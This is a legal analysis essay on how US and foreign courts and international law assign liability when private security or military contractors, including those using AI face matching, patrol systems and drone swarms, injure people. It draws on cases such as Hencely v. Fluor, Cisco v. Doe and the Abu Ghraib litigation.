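Kagan reasoned that an immunity protects even people who have broken the law. Yearsley protects a contractor only if it acted lawfully, within authority the government lawfully gave it. A contractor that invokes Yearsley is therefore arguing that it did nothing wrong, as an ordinary defendant would. She added that the government's immunity doesn't pass to those who act in its name. Justice Alito agreed that GEO had to wait to appeal but found Kagan's distinction too simple, since a police officer's qualified immunity often depends on whether the officer broke the law. He instead asked whether the delay would damage an important public interest and concluded that it wouldn't.

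The decision doesn't change what Yearsley protects, and a contractor can still win before trial if the judge accepts the defence. It matters because delay helps defendants, and GEO's appeal held up the trial for more than three years. A security company that loses a Yearsley argument over an AI system must now keep answering questions and producing records while memories are fresh and its logs still exist.

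### The bombing at Bagram

On Veterans Day 2016, Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old US Army specialist, saw a man named Ahmad Nayeb walking towards the start of a 5-kilometre race at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. When Hencely tried to question him, Nayeb set off a suicide vest, killing five people and wounding 17. The explosion fractured Hencely's skull and left him permanently disabled. The Army concluded that he had probably prevented a much worse attack.

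Nayeb was a Taliban operative who worked on the base. The military's Afghan First policy required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible. Military screeners learned of Nayeb's past involvement with the Taliban and approved him anyway. Fluor provided logistics at Bagram, and one of its subcontractors gave him a job in the vehicle yard. Fluor's contract made it responsible for overseeing the staff, and base rules required it to escort workers with Nayeb's kind of badge and keep them in constant view whenever they left their work site.

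The Army's investigators held Fluor primarily responsible. Its supervisors didn't properly understand who was in charge of Nayeb, and they kept him on although he slept at work and left his post without permission. They let him borrow tools he didn't need for his job, and he used them to build the bomb on the base. After his shifts they relied on a sign-out sheet kept by another Afghan employee instead of escorting him to the exit. On the day of the attack, nobody noticed for nearly an hour that he hadn't left.

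Sovereign immunity stopped Hencely from suing the government. He sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law, and the lower courts dismissed the case under the Burn Pit test. The Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to three on 22 April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026).

Justice Thomas wrote that no statute or constitutional provision expressly blocked the suit. The FTCA's combat exception protects the government, not contractors. *Boyle* didn't help Fluor either, because Sikorsky was sued for building what the government had asked for, while Hencely was suing Fluor for failing to follow the government's instructions. Fluor could have obeyed both the Army and South Carolina by watching Nayeb. Thomas compared Fluor's contract to the air conditioner contract, a point he took from Garland's dissent in *Saleh*. The Burn Pit test was wrong to protect conduct that the government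 had "neither ordered nor authorized".

Thomas assumed, without deciding, that the federal interest in combat can displace state law. If it can, it does so only where the conduct can reasonably count as the military's own decision and state law conflicts with that decision. He also noted that courts had long heard suits over wartime acts. In 1804 the Court made a navy captain pay for seizing a Danish ship, although he had followed orders, because the orders went beyond what Congress had allowed. Congress can protect contractors when it wants to, as it has for those that test atomic weapons. In 2008 the Defense Department told contractors not to count on the government's sovereignty to shield them from responsibility for their own actions.

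Justice Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and by Justice Kavanaugh, who as an appeals judge had joined Silberman's opinion in *Saleh*. Alito argued that the Constitution gives power over war to the federal government alone, so state injury law cannot apply to claims bound up with how it fights. He expected Fluor to defend itself by blaming the military for letting Nayeb onto the base. Jurors would then judge the Afghan First policy, lawyers would question commanders, and the parties might demand secret documents. Since South Carolina's rules usually apply the law of the place of injury, the judge might also have to work out what Afghan law said in 2016. Alito also argued that contractors who feared lawsuits would hesitate to follow orders.

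Alito is right that the defendant can bring military decisions into such a case whatever the victim alleges. But if that were a reason to stop the suit, a contractor could protect itself just by promising to blame the Army. Thomas could also answer Alito on the facts, because the Fourth Circuit itself had found that deciding Hencely's claims wouldn't require judging the military's decisions.

The ruling revived the suit but didn't find Fluor liable. Along with the Fourth Circuit's test, it also invalidated the similar tests of the D.C. Circuit and the Third Circuit, according to an August 2026 note by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. Congress could restore the wider protection by statute, or limit it further.

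### The gate on a military base

No court appears to have applied these rules to an AI security system, so how they would work must be inferred from cases about dikes, helicopters and human staff.

Suppose the gate is at a US Army base overseas, and the security company works for the Army instead of a mine. A kitchen worker employed by a catering contractor arrives one morning, and everything happens as it did at the mine, up to and including the broken arm.

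The catering firm must provide medical care and part of the lost wages under the Defense Base Act, a federal compensation scheme for contractors' employees abroad. The Act generally stops the worker from suing the catering firm but not the security company or the vendor. Constitutional law is unlikely to help even if a court found state action, because the Supreme Court held in *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001) that a victim can't sue a company working for the federal government for damages directly under the Constitution. The worker therefore has to sue under state or foreign injury law and overcome the contractors' defences.

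The easiest claim concerns the guard's violence. Armies normally give armed contractors rules on the use of force, and breaking the arm of someone who is walking away almost certainly violates them. Like Fluor, the security company would then have broken its instructions. Before *Hencely* in 2026, it could have argued in its defense that the guard was integrated into combat activities under the Army's command, but that defense is no longer enough.

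At Bagram, the Army chose to admit a risky worker for strategic reasons and relied on Fluor to supervise him. Similarly, an Army that orders AI gates accepts a risk and relies on the security company to check what the gates do. If the contract requires a person to confirm each match before a guard acts, and the company turns that step off to save money, the Army's decision to use AI wouldn't protect the company, just as Afghan First didn't protect Fluor.

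### Can a trained system meet a precise specification?

The vendor would rely on *Boyle*, but its first difficulty would be the contract. White House guidance encourages agencies to buy AI based on its results. In *Flag On The Field* (The Government Contractor, 2026), the procurement lawyer Philip Lee writes that contractors should expect to negotiate terms on performance and error rates. Like the air conditioner's cooling capacity, a maximum error rate sets a performance requirement without specifying the design. The worker could argue that the vendor trained the matcher on too few faces like those of the local staff, and that the Army had no say in this.

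The Fifth Circuit's *In re Katrina Canal Breaches Litigation* (2010) suggests how a judge might treat a government's instructions about training data. Washington Group International cleared an industrial site beside a canal in New Orleans for the Army Corps of Engineers. People who were flooded during Hurricane Katrina claimed that the company had filled holes at the site badly, letting water seep under the flood walls. The Corps had discussed the plans with the company over several rounds and rejected one as too expensive. But it required only that the fill be clean, uncontaminated and free of debris, and its own representative admitted that he couldn't say for certain what was in the hole. The court held that these instructions weren't precise enough to shield the company. An agency that tells a vendor to use lawful, representative data, and can't say what the vendor then used, has given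 similarly general instructions.

The same decision gives the vendor its best reply, which is that the government must have considered the feature that caused the harm but needn't have foreseen the harm itself. If the Corps had specified the type of fill and how to compact it, the company could have kept its defence even if nobody had thought about seepage. By that reasoning, a vendor could keep the defence if the Army had examined and approved the make-up of the training set, even if the Army hadn't realised that the software would confuse two particular workers.

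A vendor probably cannot meet the precision requirement by arguing that a finished model is the most precise specification possible. The argument would be that the model consists of millions of fixed numbers, so if the Army tested that version and ordered it installed, every later match follows from something the Army approved. But precision is required to show that an official made a judgment about the feature, and nobody at the Army judged the numbers one by one. If the vendor sells the same matcher to supermarkets, the case looks even more like that of the helicopter ordered by model number.

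Conformity raises a different problem because the matcher's errors are measured as a rate. In *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, Koesters and Lemons, two lawyers who advise contractors, observe that AI specifications tend to describe functions, that whether a system conforms is a question of probability, and that the vendor usually understands its failures better than the government does. They expect all three parts of the test to be harder for AI firms to meet. But the vendor may still be able to show conformity. If the contract allows one false match per million comparisons and the gate achieves that rate, the match that hurt the worker was within the specification. The worker would have to show that the true rate was much worse, perhaps for people of one ethnic group, or that the vendor had updated the software after the Army tested it.

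When several suppliers share one product, it is harder to say whose specification failed. The Army's mixed-reality headset, which adds digital information to what a soldier sees, is an example from outside security work. Auditors warned in 2022 that the Army was judging the headset by whether soldiers would accept it without having defined how much acceptance was enough. Microsoft first held the contract, worth up to $21.88 billion, but the Army let the defence firm Anduril take it over in April 2025, and Microsoft's hardware now runs Anduril's software. In *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor practice?* (2025), Skubisz-Gonzalez doubts that the Army could have written precise specifications for either firm, and asks who would answer if the hardware and software failed to work together.

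### Did the Army order the mistake?

The security company could argue that false matches are like the erosion in Nebraska. By the earlier estimate, a gate like this one locks by mistake about 100 times a year. If the Army knew this and ordered the gate anyway, those errors were an expected result of work it had authorised, just as the Missouri was bound to wash the land away once the dikes were up. This is a good argument about the locked gate, so a worker who sued only over a lost morning would probably fail, even if ordinary injury law covered the loss.

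The argument for immunity is weaker when the system does something nobody expected. The patrol system learned from guards' feedback to sound its siren early, which frightened a worker into a pit. The Army hadn't ordered the early siren and didn't know about it. The contractor could reply that the Army bought the system because it chooses its own methods, and so authorised whatever method it chose. But under *Hencely* the conduct must reasonably count as the military's own decision, which is hard to show if no one in the military made it. The air conditioner example in *Boyle* supports the same conclusion, since the buyer asked for cool air and left the method to the manufacturer. A court that followed this reasoning would let the suit go ahead because the behaviour was unforeseen. The worker would still have to prove that somebody was careless, which is harder when the behaviour was unforeseen.

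The result changes if the Army sets the alert threshold. Suppose that after a bombing, the commander orders the company to lower the match score at which the gate locks, because he would rather shut out innocent workers than admit one attacker. He has weighed safety against military need, which is the kind of decision Scalia wanted to protect. The company can't obey him and also satisfy a jury that thinks the threshold was too low, so a claim based on the threshold would probably fail, even after *Hencely*. *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation*, written by lawyers for contractors, likewise advises that a firm carrying out government direction has a stronger case for preemption than one using its own judgment.

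The order protects the company only for what the commander told it to do. The commander didn't tell it to use a ten-year-old photograph on the watchlist, to skip the human check, or to send guards without telling them how often the gate was wrong. Even an explicit order protects a firm under Yearsley only if the government could lawfully give it, so an instruction to use force on anyone the gate rejected might not protect the firm.

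Much would depend on how the commander came to choose the threshold. If the vendor recommended it and a busy officer signed the form, the worker would argue that the officer merely rubber-stamped it, which the Fifth Circuit doesn't accept as approval. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, argues that retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking the staff who oversee its purchases. With fewer experts, officers will rubber-stamp more recommendations. The vendor would answer that the Supreme Court refused to make the defence depend on who first proposed a design.

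The contractors can also point to Pentagon policy. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI make its own personnel responsible for how it uses such systems, and in January 2026 it ordered officials to add language permitting "any lawful use" to contracts for AI services within 180 days. If a vendor's manual says that nobody should act on an unreviewed match, and the Army uses its contractual freedom to act on one anyway, the vendor can fairly blame the Army. But the clause lets the Army use the product as it likes without instructing the vendor how to build it, so it wouldn't excuse a badly trained matcher.

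### What the vendor had to disclose

A vendor loses the *Boyle* defence if it knew of a danger that the government didn't and failed to disclose it, even if the specifications were precise and the product met them. The vendor of a face matcher may know that its product fails more often in dust or low sun, on older women, or on people who have lost weight since they were photographed. The Army couldn't learn this from an overall accuracy figure, or from a sentence in the manual refusing to guarantee accuracy, like the one Rite Aid's first vendor used. A court would probably want the warning to be specific enough for an officer to act on, because the Supreme Court created this condition so that officials would have the facts they need to decide.

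The wording, though, covers only dangers the supplier knew about, not those it should have discovered. A vendor that never tests its matcher on people like the base's workers has nothing to report. The Court wanted to stop firms from hiding risks, but its test may favor firms that avoid finding them. An Army contract could solve this by requiring the tests, because a vendor that skipped them would then not meet the conformity condition.

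A vendor that exaggerated its product's accuracy could also face the False Claims Act, which punishes firms that obtain government money through false statements. Koesters and Lemons warn that promises about accuracy, bias and human control could support such a case, and that a former employee of the vendor can bring it on the government's behalf. Any money recovered is split between the government and the whistleblower, so the worker gets none.

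### When the shield holds

Whatever their contract says, contractors can argue that they will add the cost of liability to their prices, so the taxpayer ends up paying for a claim that sovereign immunity was meant to prevent. Scalia accepted this argument for designs the government had ordered. Thomas was less persuaded where the government had ordered nothing of the kind, and noted that states may generally tax and regulate federal contractors like anyone else, even if this raises the price of their services. In 1943 the Court had let Pennsylvania apply its milk prices to a firm supplying an army base. For a gate, liability might also prevent injuries, since a company that expects to pay for broken arms has a reason to have someone check the match first.

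Secrecy may protect firms where preemption doesn't. The worker needs the match score, the threshold and the watchlist entry, and in a war zone the Army may regard all three as sensitive. It could claim the state-secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. Alito noted that the government hadn't ruled this out in Hencely's case, though the government treats the privilege as a last resort. Skubisz-Gonzalez similarly argues that confidentiality around military equipment can keep injured people from learning which part failed and whom to sue. Secrecy would hinder the claim over the guard's violence least, since the worker could describe the violence to a jury without those records.

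Suppose the Army chose the matcher, set the threshold and ordered guards to respond at once, and the guard followed the rules on force because the message said the worker was armed. The worker would then lose every claim except the one under the Defense Base Act. The firms did what the Army told them, and the worker can't sue the Army because the FTCA excludes injuries in foreign countries. The Defense Base Act would still cover the worker's hospital bills. If the drone had followed a farmer outside the fence and the same guard had hurt the farmer, the Act wouldn't apply, because the farmer isn't a contractor's employee. The farmer would have no right to payment from anyone, whereas the Yearsley family could seek compensation from the federal government.

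## Can people harmed abroad sue the firm in its home country?

Courts where the injury happened may be corrupt or closed, or the law may bar them from hearing claims against foreign contractors, as Order 17 did in Iraq. The firm's home country usually has working courts, and the firm keeps its money there. From 1980, foreign victims of torture and similar abuses could bring some of these suits in the United States under an eighteenth-century statute, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended nearly all of them.

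### Two American statutes

In 1784 someone assaulted a French diplomat in Philadelphia, and a few years later a New York constable entered the Dutch ambassador's house to arrest a servant. Both incidents caused diplomatic trouble, and the national government had no courts that could deal with them. The first Congress responded in 1789 with the Alien Tort Statute (ATS). It gives federal courts jurisdiction over suits by foreigners for torts "committed in violation of the law of nations", the old name for international law, or of a US treaty.

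Jurisdiction is a court's power to hear a kind of case, while a cause of action is a person's right to sue over a particular wrong. The Alien Tort Statute (ATS) gives courts jurisdiction but doesn't mention a cause of action. Lawyers in 1789 saw no problem with this, because they thought judges found such rights in the common law. William Blackstone's treatise, which they relied on, listed three offences against the law of nations: violating safe conducts (official promises of safe passage), infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy. American judges now think that somebody has to create a cause of action, and that this is normally Congress's job.

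People rarely used the statute until 1980, when an appeals court let a Paraguayan family sue a police official for torturing a teenager to death. Human rights lawyers later used it against companies. In 1996 EarthRights (2026), an American legal charity, brought the first such case against a US firm. It accused the oil company Unocal of knowingly helping Myanmar's army to commit forced labour, rape and killings in connection with a gas pipeline.

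The Supreme Court first interpreted the statute in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). Mexicans working for US drug agents had kidnapped a Mexican doctor, held him overnight and flown him to Texas. The doctor later sued one of them. The Court held that the ATS creates no right to sue, but that judges could recognise a few new claims. The claimant had to rely on an international rule as widely accepted and precisely defined as Blackstone's three, and the judge had to think it prudent to allow the suit when Congress hadn't. The doctor lost because no rule that clear prohibited detaining someone for less than a day. A worker whom guards held for an hour after a false alert would have lost too, so the ATS was useful only against grave abuses.

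Later rulings excluded suits over wrongs that happened wholly abroad, suits against foreign corporations, and suits that relied only on general business decisions made in the United States. That left mainly suits against American firms whose staff in the United States had taken part in the abuse. Batt (2026) points out in *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse* that technology companies fitted this description unusually well, because their employees can support persecution on another continent from Silicon Valley.

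Congress created a second route with the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 (TVPA). It gives torture victims and the families of people killed without trial an express right to sue, whether they are American or foreign. But it covers only individuals who acted with a foreign government's authority, so nobody can use it to sue a company or someone who tortured prisoners for the United States.

### The interrogators at Abu Ghraib

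In 2003 the US military held thousands of Iraqis at Abu Ghraib and didn't have enough interrogators. The government hired some from CACI, a Virginia company, through a contract issued by an Interior Department official in Arizona. The contract documents put CACI's interrogators under military command, but according to the Fourth Circuit's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026), the army supervised them badly, and the interrogators told military police to abuse prisoners. CACI had worried that many of the people it sent weren't qualified. Its headquarters received reports of abuse in October 2003 and did nothing to prevent more.

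The prisoners included Suhail Al Shimari, a school principal, Asa'ad Al-Zuba'e, a fruit vendor, and Salah Al-Ejaili, a journalist. Military police subjected them to abuses including sexual assault, forced nudity, dog attacks and prolonged stress positions. The men claimed that CACI's interrogators had conspired with the police to soften them up for questioning, but didn't claim that CACI's employees had touched them.

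They and a fourth man sued in 2008 with 20 claims, some under the ATS and some under state injury law. The plaintiffs later dropped the state-law claims, which the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Saleh* had made risky. In 2013 the trial judge dismissed the ATS claims because the abuse had happened in Iraq, but the Fourth Circuit revived them a year later. The judge later removed the fourth man from the case and rejected the claim that CACI was directly liable. The first jury, in April 2024, couldn't agree. In November 2024 a second jury found that CACI had conspired in torture and other cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. It awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, $42 million in all.

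The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one on 12 March 2026. CACI argued that the statute didn't apply to conduct in Iraq. The majority answered that the United States had complete control of Iraq's prisons at the time, and that no other government was running the country, so a verdict couldn't offend another government's authority. It also relied on what CACI did in the United States, including its hiring and an attempted cover-up, according to Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026). CACI couldn't share the government's immunity because it had never argued that the government authorised the particular acts.

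The verdict made a company pay for violence that other people carried out, so it would have been a useful precedent against a firm that directs guards by software. But it rested on conspiracy, which requires an agreement. CACI's interrogators gave instructions to the police who abused the prisoners, whereas a firm whose system sends a guard to a fence usually hasn't agreed with anyone that the guard should hurt people.

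### Cisco and the Golden Shield

China banned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, in 1999 and began to imprison and torture its members. It wanted a national surveillance system, known as the Golden Shield, that could find them online, but its own engineers couldn't yet build one. Justice Sotomayor's dissent in the Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) describes the allegations against Cisco, a California technology company. Cisco allegedly won contracts to develop the system after China chose it to submit designs in 2001. Its Chinese marketing promised to serve the campaign against Falun Gong, and its internal files called the movement an "evil cult". Engineers in San Jose allegedly helped build software that identified members from their internet use. Cisco later added video surveillance which, combined with face recognition, became a main way of identifying members at protests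 and religious gatherings.

*The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Scheffer, 2026) quotes a brief alleging that officials poured ice water on a prisoner and confronted him with his own emails. If the allegations are true, the system mostly found the people officials were looking for. Better matching or a second reviewer would have protected the shoppers whom British and New Zealand stores wrongly accused, but greater accuracy would have made this persecution worse.

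The victims sued Cisco and two executives in 2011 for aiding and abetting torture and six other violations of international law. A judge dismissed the case in 2014, and the Ninth Circuit revived most of it in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023). No trial has tested the allegations, which the Supreme Court had to assume were true.

On 23 June 2026 the Court ruled for Cisco. Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, held that the ATS gives judges no power to create new rights to sue over breaches of international law. The ruling did not affect Blackstone's three offences. Because judges can't create a claim for torture itself, nobody can be liable under the ATS for helping with it.

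The Court also held that the TVPA doesn't cover aiding and abetting. The statute applies to an individual who "subjects" another to torture, which Barrett read as causing the victim to undergo it. Someone who helps may be several steps removed from the torturer. A person who orders torture can still be liable. Justices Kagan and Jackson agreed with the result but not with all of Barrett's reasoning, and only Sotomayor dissented on this point.

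### Should judges or Congress decide who can sue?

Barrett based her argument on the separation of powers. Deciding who may sue, and over what, means weighing victims' interests against other concerns, and the Court now treats that as a job for legislators. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to "define and punish" offences against the law of nations. Congress has created a right to sue over torture, and set its limits, in the TVPA.

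Barrett was also concerned about foreign policy. To win, the plaintiffs would have had to prove that China's government tortured people, because a firm can't be liable for aiding torture that didn't happen. A Ninth Circuit judge had warned in 2023 that such a finding could seriously harm relations with China. Barrett added that the Supreme Court had never allowed a new ATS claim, so keeping the possibility open only misled victims. Judge Quattlebaum, who had voted against the Abu Ghraib plaintiffs, thought their 18 years of litigation illustrated the point.

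Sotomayor replied that *Sosa* had already considered and rejected these objections. She saw no reason why judges could hear claims over piracy but not over torture, which is just as widely condemned. Barrett answered that judges in 1789 thought they were finding those three claims in existing law, not inventing them. But Sotomayor showed that early officials hadn't limited the statute to those three. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, thought it covered suits over Americans who had abducted slaves from Spanish Florida. In 1795 the attorney general reached a similar view about Americans who had joined in plundering a British colony in Sierra Leone.

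She also noted that Congress and presidents had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and that China, which had objected to an earlier ATS case, hadn't objected to this one. Refusing to hear a case can also cause diplomatic trouble. The Philippines, for example, once urged American judges to hear Filipinos' suits over abuses under its former president, Ferdinand Marcos. Congress could have overruled *Sosa* at any time in 22 years but never did.

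The majority's best argument is that elected legislators should decide which foreign wrongs American courts take on. That argument is a weaker reason for ending this suit, because the defendant, Cisco, was an American company and much of its alleged conduct took place in California. As White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) notes, the Court could have rejected only claims for aiding and abetting, which would have been enough for Cisco to win.

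### What the ruling means for makers of surveillance systems

The decision helps vendors more than guards, because vendors almost always contribute to abuse by helping someone else commit it. Batt expects technology executives to escape the TVPA altogether now, and thinks their risk of personal liability may have been the strongest check on such contracts. White & Case predicts fewer large settlements, which could matter more than lost verdicts because many ATS plaintiffs had settled and few had won at trial.

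Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who joined a brief for the plaintiffs, argues that the ruling leaves American firms free to equip repressive governments. He quotes the law professor Harold Koh's fear that the United States will become "a safe harbor for digital abusers". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that sympathised with the ruling, expects ATS suits to fall to around their historical level, close to zero.

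Most vendors would have been safe under the old rules too. By 2022 people had brought only about 300 ATS suits, and 52 of them had succeeded. The plaintiffs could accuse Cisco because it had allegedly tailored its products to a campaign of persecution and advertised that it had done so. A company that sold an ordinary face matcher to a police force without knowing how the police would use it would probably have won under *Sosa*.

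### How the Abu Ghraib verdict ended

CACI had asked the Fourth Circuit to reconsider its March decision. After *Cisco*, the three Iraqis argued that their claims corresponded to piracy, one of the offences the Supreme Court had left alone. They said that CACI, like pirates, had acted cruelly for profit, without any government's authority and where no foreign government was in control (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I*, 2026). The judges had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March.

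On 28 August 2026 the Fourth Circuit withdrew that opinion and ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case. Judge Quattlebaum wrote separately that piracy means robbery at sea, and that if torture in a prison counted, so would any human rights violation. The court didn't say that the jury had been wrong about what happened at Abu Ghraib.

Al-Ejaili said that history would show "it was the Supreme Court that denied us justice", according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026). The Center, which represents the three men, announced on 30 November 2026 that they had asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict.

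### Suing under ordinary injury law

Battery and false imprisonment are torts in every US state, so a torture victim can sue over them without relying on international law. The Cisco plaintiffs included such claims, but the trial judge declined to hear them after dismissing the rest of the suit in 2014. The plaintiffs now argue before the Ninth Circuit that the ATS gives federal courts power to hear these claims because the alleged torts were against foreigners and also violated international law. In their view, the Supreme Court abolished only the claims that judges had created.

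Cisco replies that the plaintiffs should have raised this argument years ago, and that the Constitution doesn't allow federal courts to hear state-law cases on that basis. It also says the argument would bring back the suits that the Supreme Court has just ended. The two sides filed their briefs in September 2026. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026), by a lawyer who joined a brief for the plaintiffs, says the statute obviously covers state-law claims. If the plaintiffs lose, they could still try a state court, unless the deadline for suing has passed.

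American judges also often apply foreign law to injuries abroad. In 2024 a Florida jury held the banana company Chiquita liable under Colombian law for financing a paramilitary group that had killed the plaintiffs' relatives. In 2025 a New York jury ordered the French bank BNP Paribas to pay three Sudanese refugees about $20 million under Swiss law, for helping Sudan's government while it persecuted them.

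Contractors in war zones had an extra defence against ordinary injury claims until April 2026, when *Hencely v. Fluor* rejected the broad form of preemption developed in *Saleh* and the Burn Pit litigation. Two months later *Cisco* abolished the international-law claims that had avoided that defence. The three Iraqis had already dropped their ordinary injury claims and kept their international-law claims. The Fourth Circuit dismissed their case without prejudice, so in principle they could sue again under ordinary injury law. But Virginia normally allows two years for such claims, and the abuse happened in 2003.

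Suppose the mine in the gate example is in a country without working courts and the security company is from Virginia. The worker could sue the company in Virginia for the guard's battery. The judge would probably apply the law of the country where the mine is, and might dismiss the case if that country's courts could handle it fairly. The worker would need evidence that they couldn't, and would have to find an American lawyer before the filing deadline.

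### Suing in other home countries

English courts will normally hear a claim against a company based in England unless another country is clearly the better place for it. Even then, they may hear the case if the claimant couldn't get justice in the other country. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court allowed about 1,800 Zambian villagers to sue the mining group Vedanta in England over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine, partly because they couldn't have paid for such a case in Zambia. The Court said a parent company may owe a duty of care to people near a subsidiary's site if it takes over or supervises the relevant work, or publicly claims to do so. Claimants could make that argument against a British security group that told its foreign subsidiaries to send guards in response to AI matches no one had reviewed.

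A firm that only equips someone else's force is harder to sue. African Minerals, a British company, gave money, vehicles and accommodation to the police who protected its iron ore mine in Sierra Leone. The police used violence against local people in 2010 and 2012, and the victims sued the company in London. The Court of Appeal rejected their claims in 2020. Under English law, helping someone who then commits a tort doesn't make the helper liable unless the two shared a plan to do the wrongful act. A vendor that sold face-matching software to the same police would rely on that rule.

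Claimants suing in Canada have had more success in cases about guards. In 2013 guards at the Escobal silver mine in Guatemala shot protesters, and seven men sued the mine's owner, Tahoe Resources, in British Columbia. The province's Court of Appeal let the case proceed in 2017 because of the risk that Guatemala's courts wouldn't treat the men fairly. The company that later bought Tahoe settled in 2019 and apologised.

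In the EU, a court in the country where a company is based can't refuse a case just because a court outside the EU would be more convenient. The home court will usually apply the law of the place where the damage happened. The nearest European equivalent of the Cisco case is a criminal case in France, where victims can join a prosecution and claim damages. In 2021 investigating judges charged former executives of Amesys, which had sold internet surveillance equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, with complicity in torture.

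These suits can take more than a decade to reach full trial. Residents of Ogale and Bille, in the Niger Delta, began claims against Shell in London over oil pollution in 2015. The UK Supreme Court allowed the claims to proceed in 2021. In June 2025 a High Court judge ruled on preliminary questions of Nigerian law, and the full trial is due in 2027. A claim over an AI system could take as long, and a security company that overwrites its camera footage after a month would have destroyed the best evidence before the first hearing.

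### The Gaza aid sites

Suppose an American guard shot a Palestinian at one of the Gaza aid sites in 2025, and the victim wanted to sue. The published evidence about AI there rests on one contractor's disputed account of face recognition, and even in that account the guards themselves decided to shoot.

The ATS no longer covers such a case. The TVPA doesn't apply to companies, and the victim could use it against an individual guard only by showing that the guard had tortured or deliberately killed someone with a foreign government's authority. That leaves a battery or negligence claim in the company's home state, probably under the law in force in Gaza. Filing deadlines of two or three years might not have passed. Because the guards worked for a private foundation, the company would struggle to argue that the US government ordered their actions.

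The victim would have the most trouble proving who fired. Israeli soldiers were also shooting near the sites, and a company would blame them if it could. Footage from the shared control room might show who fired, and an American court can order a defendant to hand over recordings it still has. A person whom staff photographed for looking "out of place" but did not hurt would probably have no American claim, even if the picture did go into a face database.

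UG Solutions, an American company that guarded the sites, has sought more work in Gaza. It said it had given information and proposals to the US-led Board of Peace, according to a news report republished in Isenberg (2026), *US firm that secured aid sites talking with administration about new role*. If the US government itself hired the company, people its guards injured would also have to overcome the government-contractor defences.

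## What do international rules and voluntary codes ask of states and firms?

A government that hires a security company can sometimes protect it from lawsuits, but under international law the government may then have to answer for the company's conduct. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, but international courts treat most of them as binding custom.

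A state is responsible if the law attributes an act to it and the act breaches one of its duties, such as the human rights duty not to detain people arbitrarily. A state can breach most of these duties without anyone having a guilty mind, so it can be responsible for a detention even if no court could convict anyone for it.

### When a firm's act counts as the state's own

States normally answer for their officials and not for private firms. Article 5 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility makes an exception for a firm that the state's law has empowered to use governmental authority, as long as the firm was using that authority at the time. The Commission gives the example of a security company whose staff guard prisoners. Under Article 7, the state answers even if the firm exceeded its powers or disobeyed instructions.

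This test depends on whom the law empowered, so AI makes little difference to it. Suppose a company guards an immigration detention centre, its cameras wrongly identify a detainee as the man who attacked an officer, and staff lock him in solitary confinement. The state couldn't escape responsibility by showing that the software made the mistake, or that the company had skipped a human check its contract required. Companies already use drones, AI-enabled cameras and biometric data in border and migration management, according to *Revisiting the International Regulation of Private Military and Security Companies* (Opinio Juris, 2025).

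Guarding the gate at a private mine usually falls outside Article 5, because the guards rely on the owner's right to exclude people. Their acts don't become the state's just because the state licenses them. State ownership of a mine doesn't make the guards' acts the state's either, unless the law also gives the mine some of the state's authority.

Article 8 covers firms without official powers that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, has made control hard to prove. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped choose their targets. But it held that the United States wasn't responsible for the contras' abuses, because the United States hadn't had effective control of the operations in which they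 occurred. By that standard, paying for a security company's cameras and approving its general plans doesn't make a state responsible for how a guard treats someone.

A state can be responsible for what a firm does on its instructions, even if another government hired the firm. A Spanish company guarded Ecuador's embassy in London while Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, was living there. In court documents that ICoCA summarises, Assange alleged that the company had recorded his meetings, including those with his lawyers, and given the recordings to the CIA. If the CIA told the company to make the recordings, the spying would count as an act of the United States.

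State responsibility is less clear when a machine chooses its own method. Suppose a government tells a company to keep intruders away from a pipeline, and the company's patrol system learns to sound its siren early, which frightens someone into a pit. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions doesn't generally take on the risk that a firm will carry them out unlawfully. If the firm's conduct went beyond the instructions, responsibility depends on whether that conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly outside it. Scaring people away is part of guarding a pipeline, so the government might well be responsible. It would have a better defence if the system had learned to follow people home, because that is further removed from guarding the pipeline.

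AI can also make control easier to prove. A government that supplies the watchlist, sets the match threshold and sees each alert on a shared screen directs every stop more closely than Washington directed the contras, and the logs would be evidence of this. But officials also have a reason not to supervise, because a government that bought the same service without supervising its use would be harder to hold responsible.

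Responsibility is hardest to assign when drone swarms attack. Štandekar (2026) calls the accountability issues "paradigm-shifting" in *PMSCs meet AI-driven swarm drones*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict & Security Law*. A swarm may attack based on the combined readings of many machines, so investigators may find no moment when an official directed the attack. *Whose Decision Was It?*, an analysis of swarms in Ukraine from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, argues that the decision comes long before the swarm flies, when engineers and commanders choose the rule for combining the readings. On this view, their choice determines who can later be held responsible.

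That analysis concerns swarms in a war between states, but its point also applies to contractors. If army officers approved the rule for a contractor's swarm, a court could reasonably treat their approval as direction. If the contractor's engineers chose the rule and the army only bought the swarm, the state would probably not be responsible under the effective control test.

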